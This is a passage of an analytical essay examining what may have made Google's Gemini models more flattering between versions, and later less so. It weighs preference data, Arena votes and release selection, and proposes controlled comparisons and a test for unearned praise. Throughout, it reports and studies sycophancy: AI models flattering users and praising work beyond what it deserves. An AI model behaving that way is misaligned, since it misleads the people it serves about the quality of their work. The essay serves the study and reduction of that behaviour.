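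Product feedback is a better-supported explanation, because Google mentioned it. When Pichai announced the June version of 2.5 Pro, he wrote that Google had "heard your feedback" and improved the style and structure of the answers. He didn't say what the feedback was or whether it went into training. Users' ratings contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o, so something similar could plausibly have happened at Google.

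Google's own preference data could have made Gemini more flattering even without data from the public. Cheng and colleagues found that existing preference datasets reward several kinds of social sycophancy, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Google also used AI critics to grade answers, and these may have their own biases. Gemini may also have learned flattery from the example answers it imitated earlier in its training. Some of Google's artificial training data comes from earlier Gemini models, so one version's flattery could pass to the next.

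The Arena could have contributed to any increase in flattery in two ways, through training on its votes and through the use of its scores to choose which version to release. The effect of the choice is easier to estimate. Among ten versions, the one with the highest Arena score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the ten versions' scores on Keough's flattery scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a correlation of 0.3 with their Arena scores. The winner would then be, on average, about 0.14 points more flattering than the mean (1.54 × 0.3 × 0.3).

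Flash's score on prompts demanding praise rose by 0.89 points between 2.0 and 2.5. Choosing one release by Arena score would explain about a sixth of that rise. This estimate rests on two assumptions that are both guesses, and the effect could build up over several releases if each new version started from the last winner. But even if flattery and Arena score were perfectly correlated, the flattery scores of ten candidate versions would need a standard deviation of 0.58 points for choosing the top one to produce the whole rise. That is almost as large as the spread among the study's eight models, which came from three generations.

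Training on the votes could have had a larger effect, but nobody outside Google knows whether Google did this. All these pressures probably still existed when Google trained Gemini 3, so none of them alone explains why flattery fell. A deliberate effort by Google, of the kind Hassabis described, explains it better. It would also mean that Google could reduce flattery without losing first place.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

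Google could find out more by changing one thing at a time and giving every resulting model the same prompts.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Example answers | Checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning |
| Preferences of Google's raters | Copies trained with and without the raters' data |
| Arena votes and prompts | Copies trained with and without Arena data |
| Feedback from app users | Copies trained with and without that feedback |
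| Checkable answers | Checkpoints from before and after that training |
| Choice by Arena score | The released version and the private variants Google rejected |
| App instructions | The same model with and without them |

The copies would need the same amount of training, because a model trained on less data might flatter less for that reason alone. Causes can also combine, as OpenAI suspected they had in GPT-4o. Testing every combination of five training ingredients would mean training 32 models, far too many if the models are large. Google could more realistically start with all the ingredients and remove one at a time, perhaps on a smaller Gemini.

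The test should measure unearned praise as well as agreement, since praise is what users of 2.5 Pro complained about. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares the praise in an answer with the amount that the user's work deserves, given what one would expect of that user. A five-year-old deserves some praise for getting a sum right, but an engineer does not. The paper reports excessive praise in 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, but its main results include no Gemini model.

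Such a test would not need to be large. If one version praises too much in 45% of its answers and another in 55%, about 400 answers from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. People should judge at least a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced each one.

Outsiders can compare the app with the API, as Klem and Peters did, but only Google has the checkpoints and the rejected variants. The easiest comparison for Google is between released and rejected versions, since it requires no new training, only the private variants Google has kept and the Arena scores it already received.
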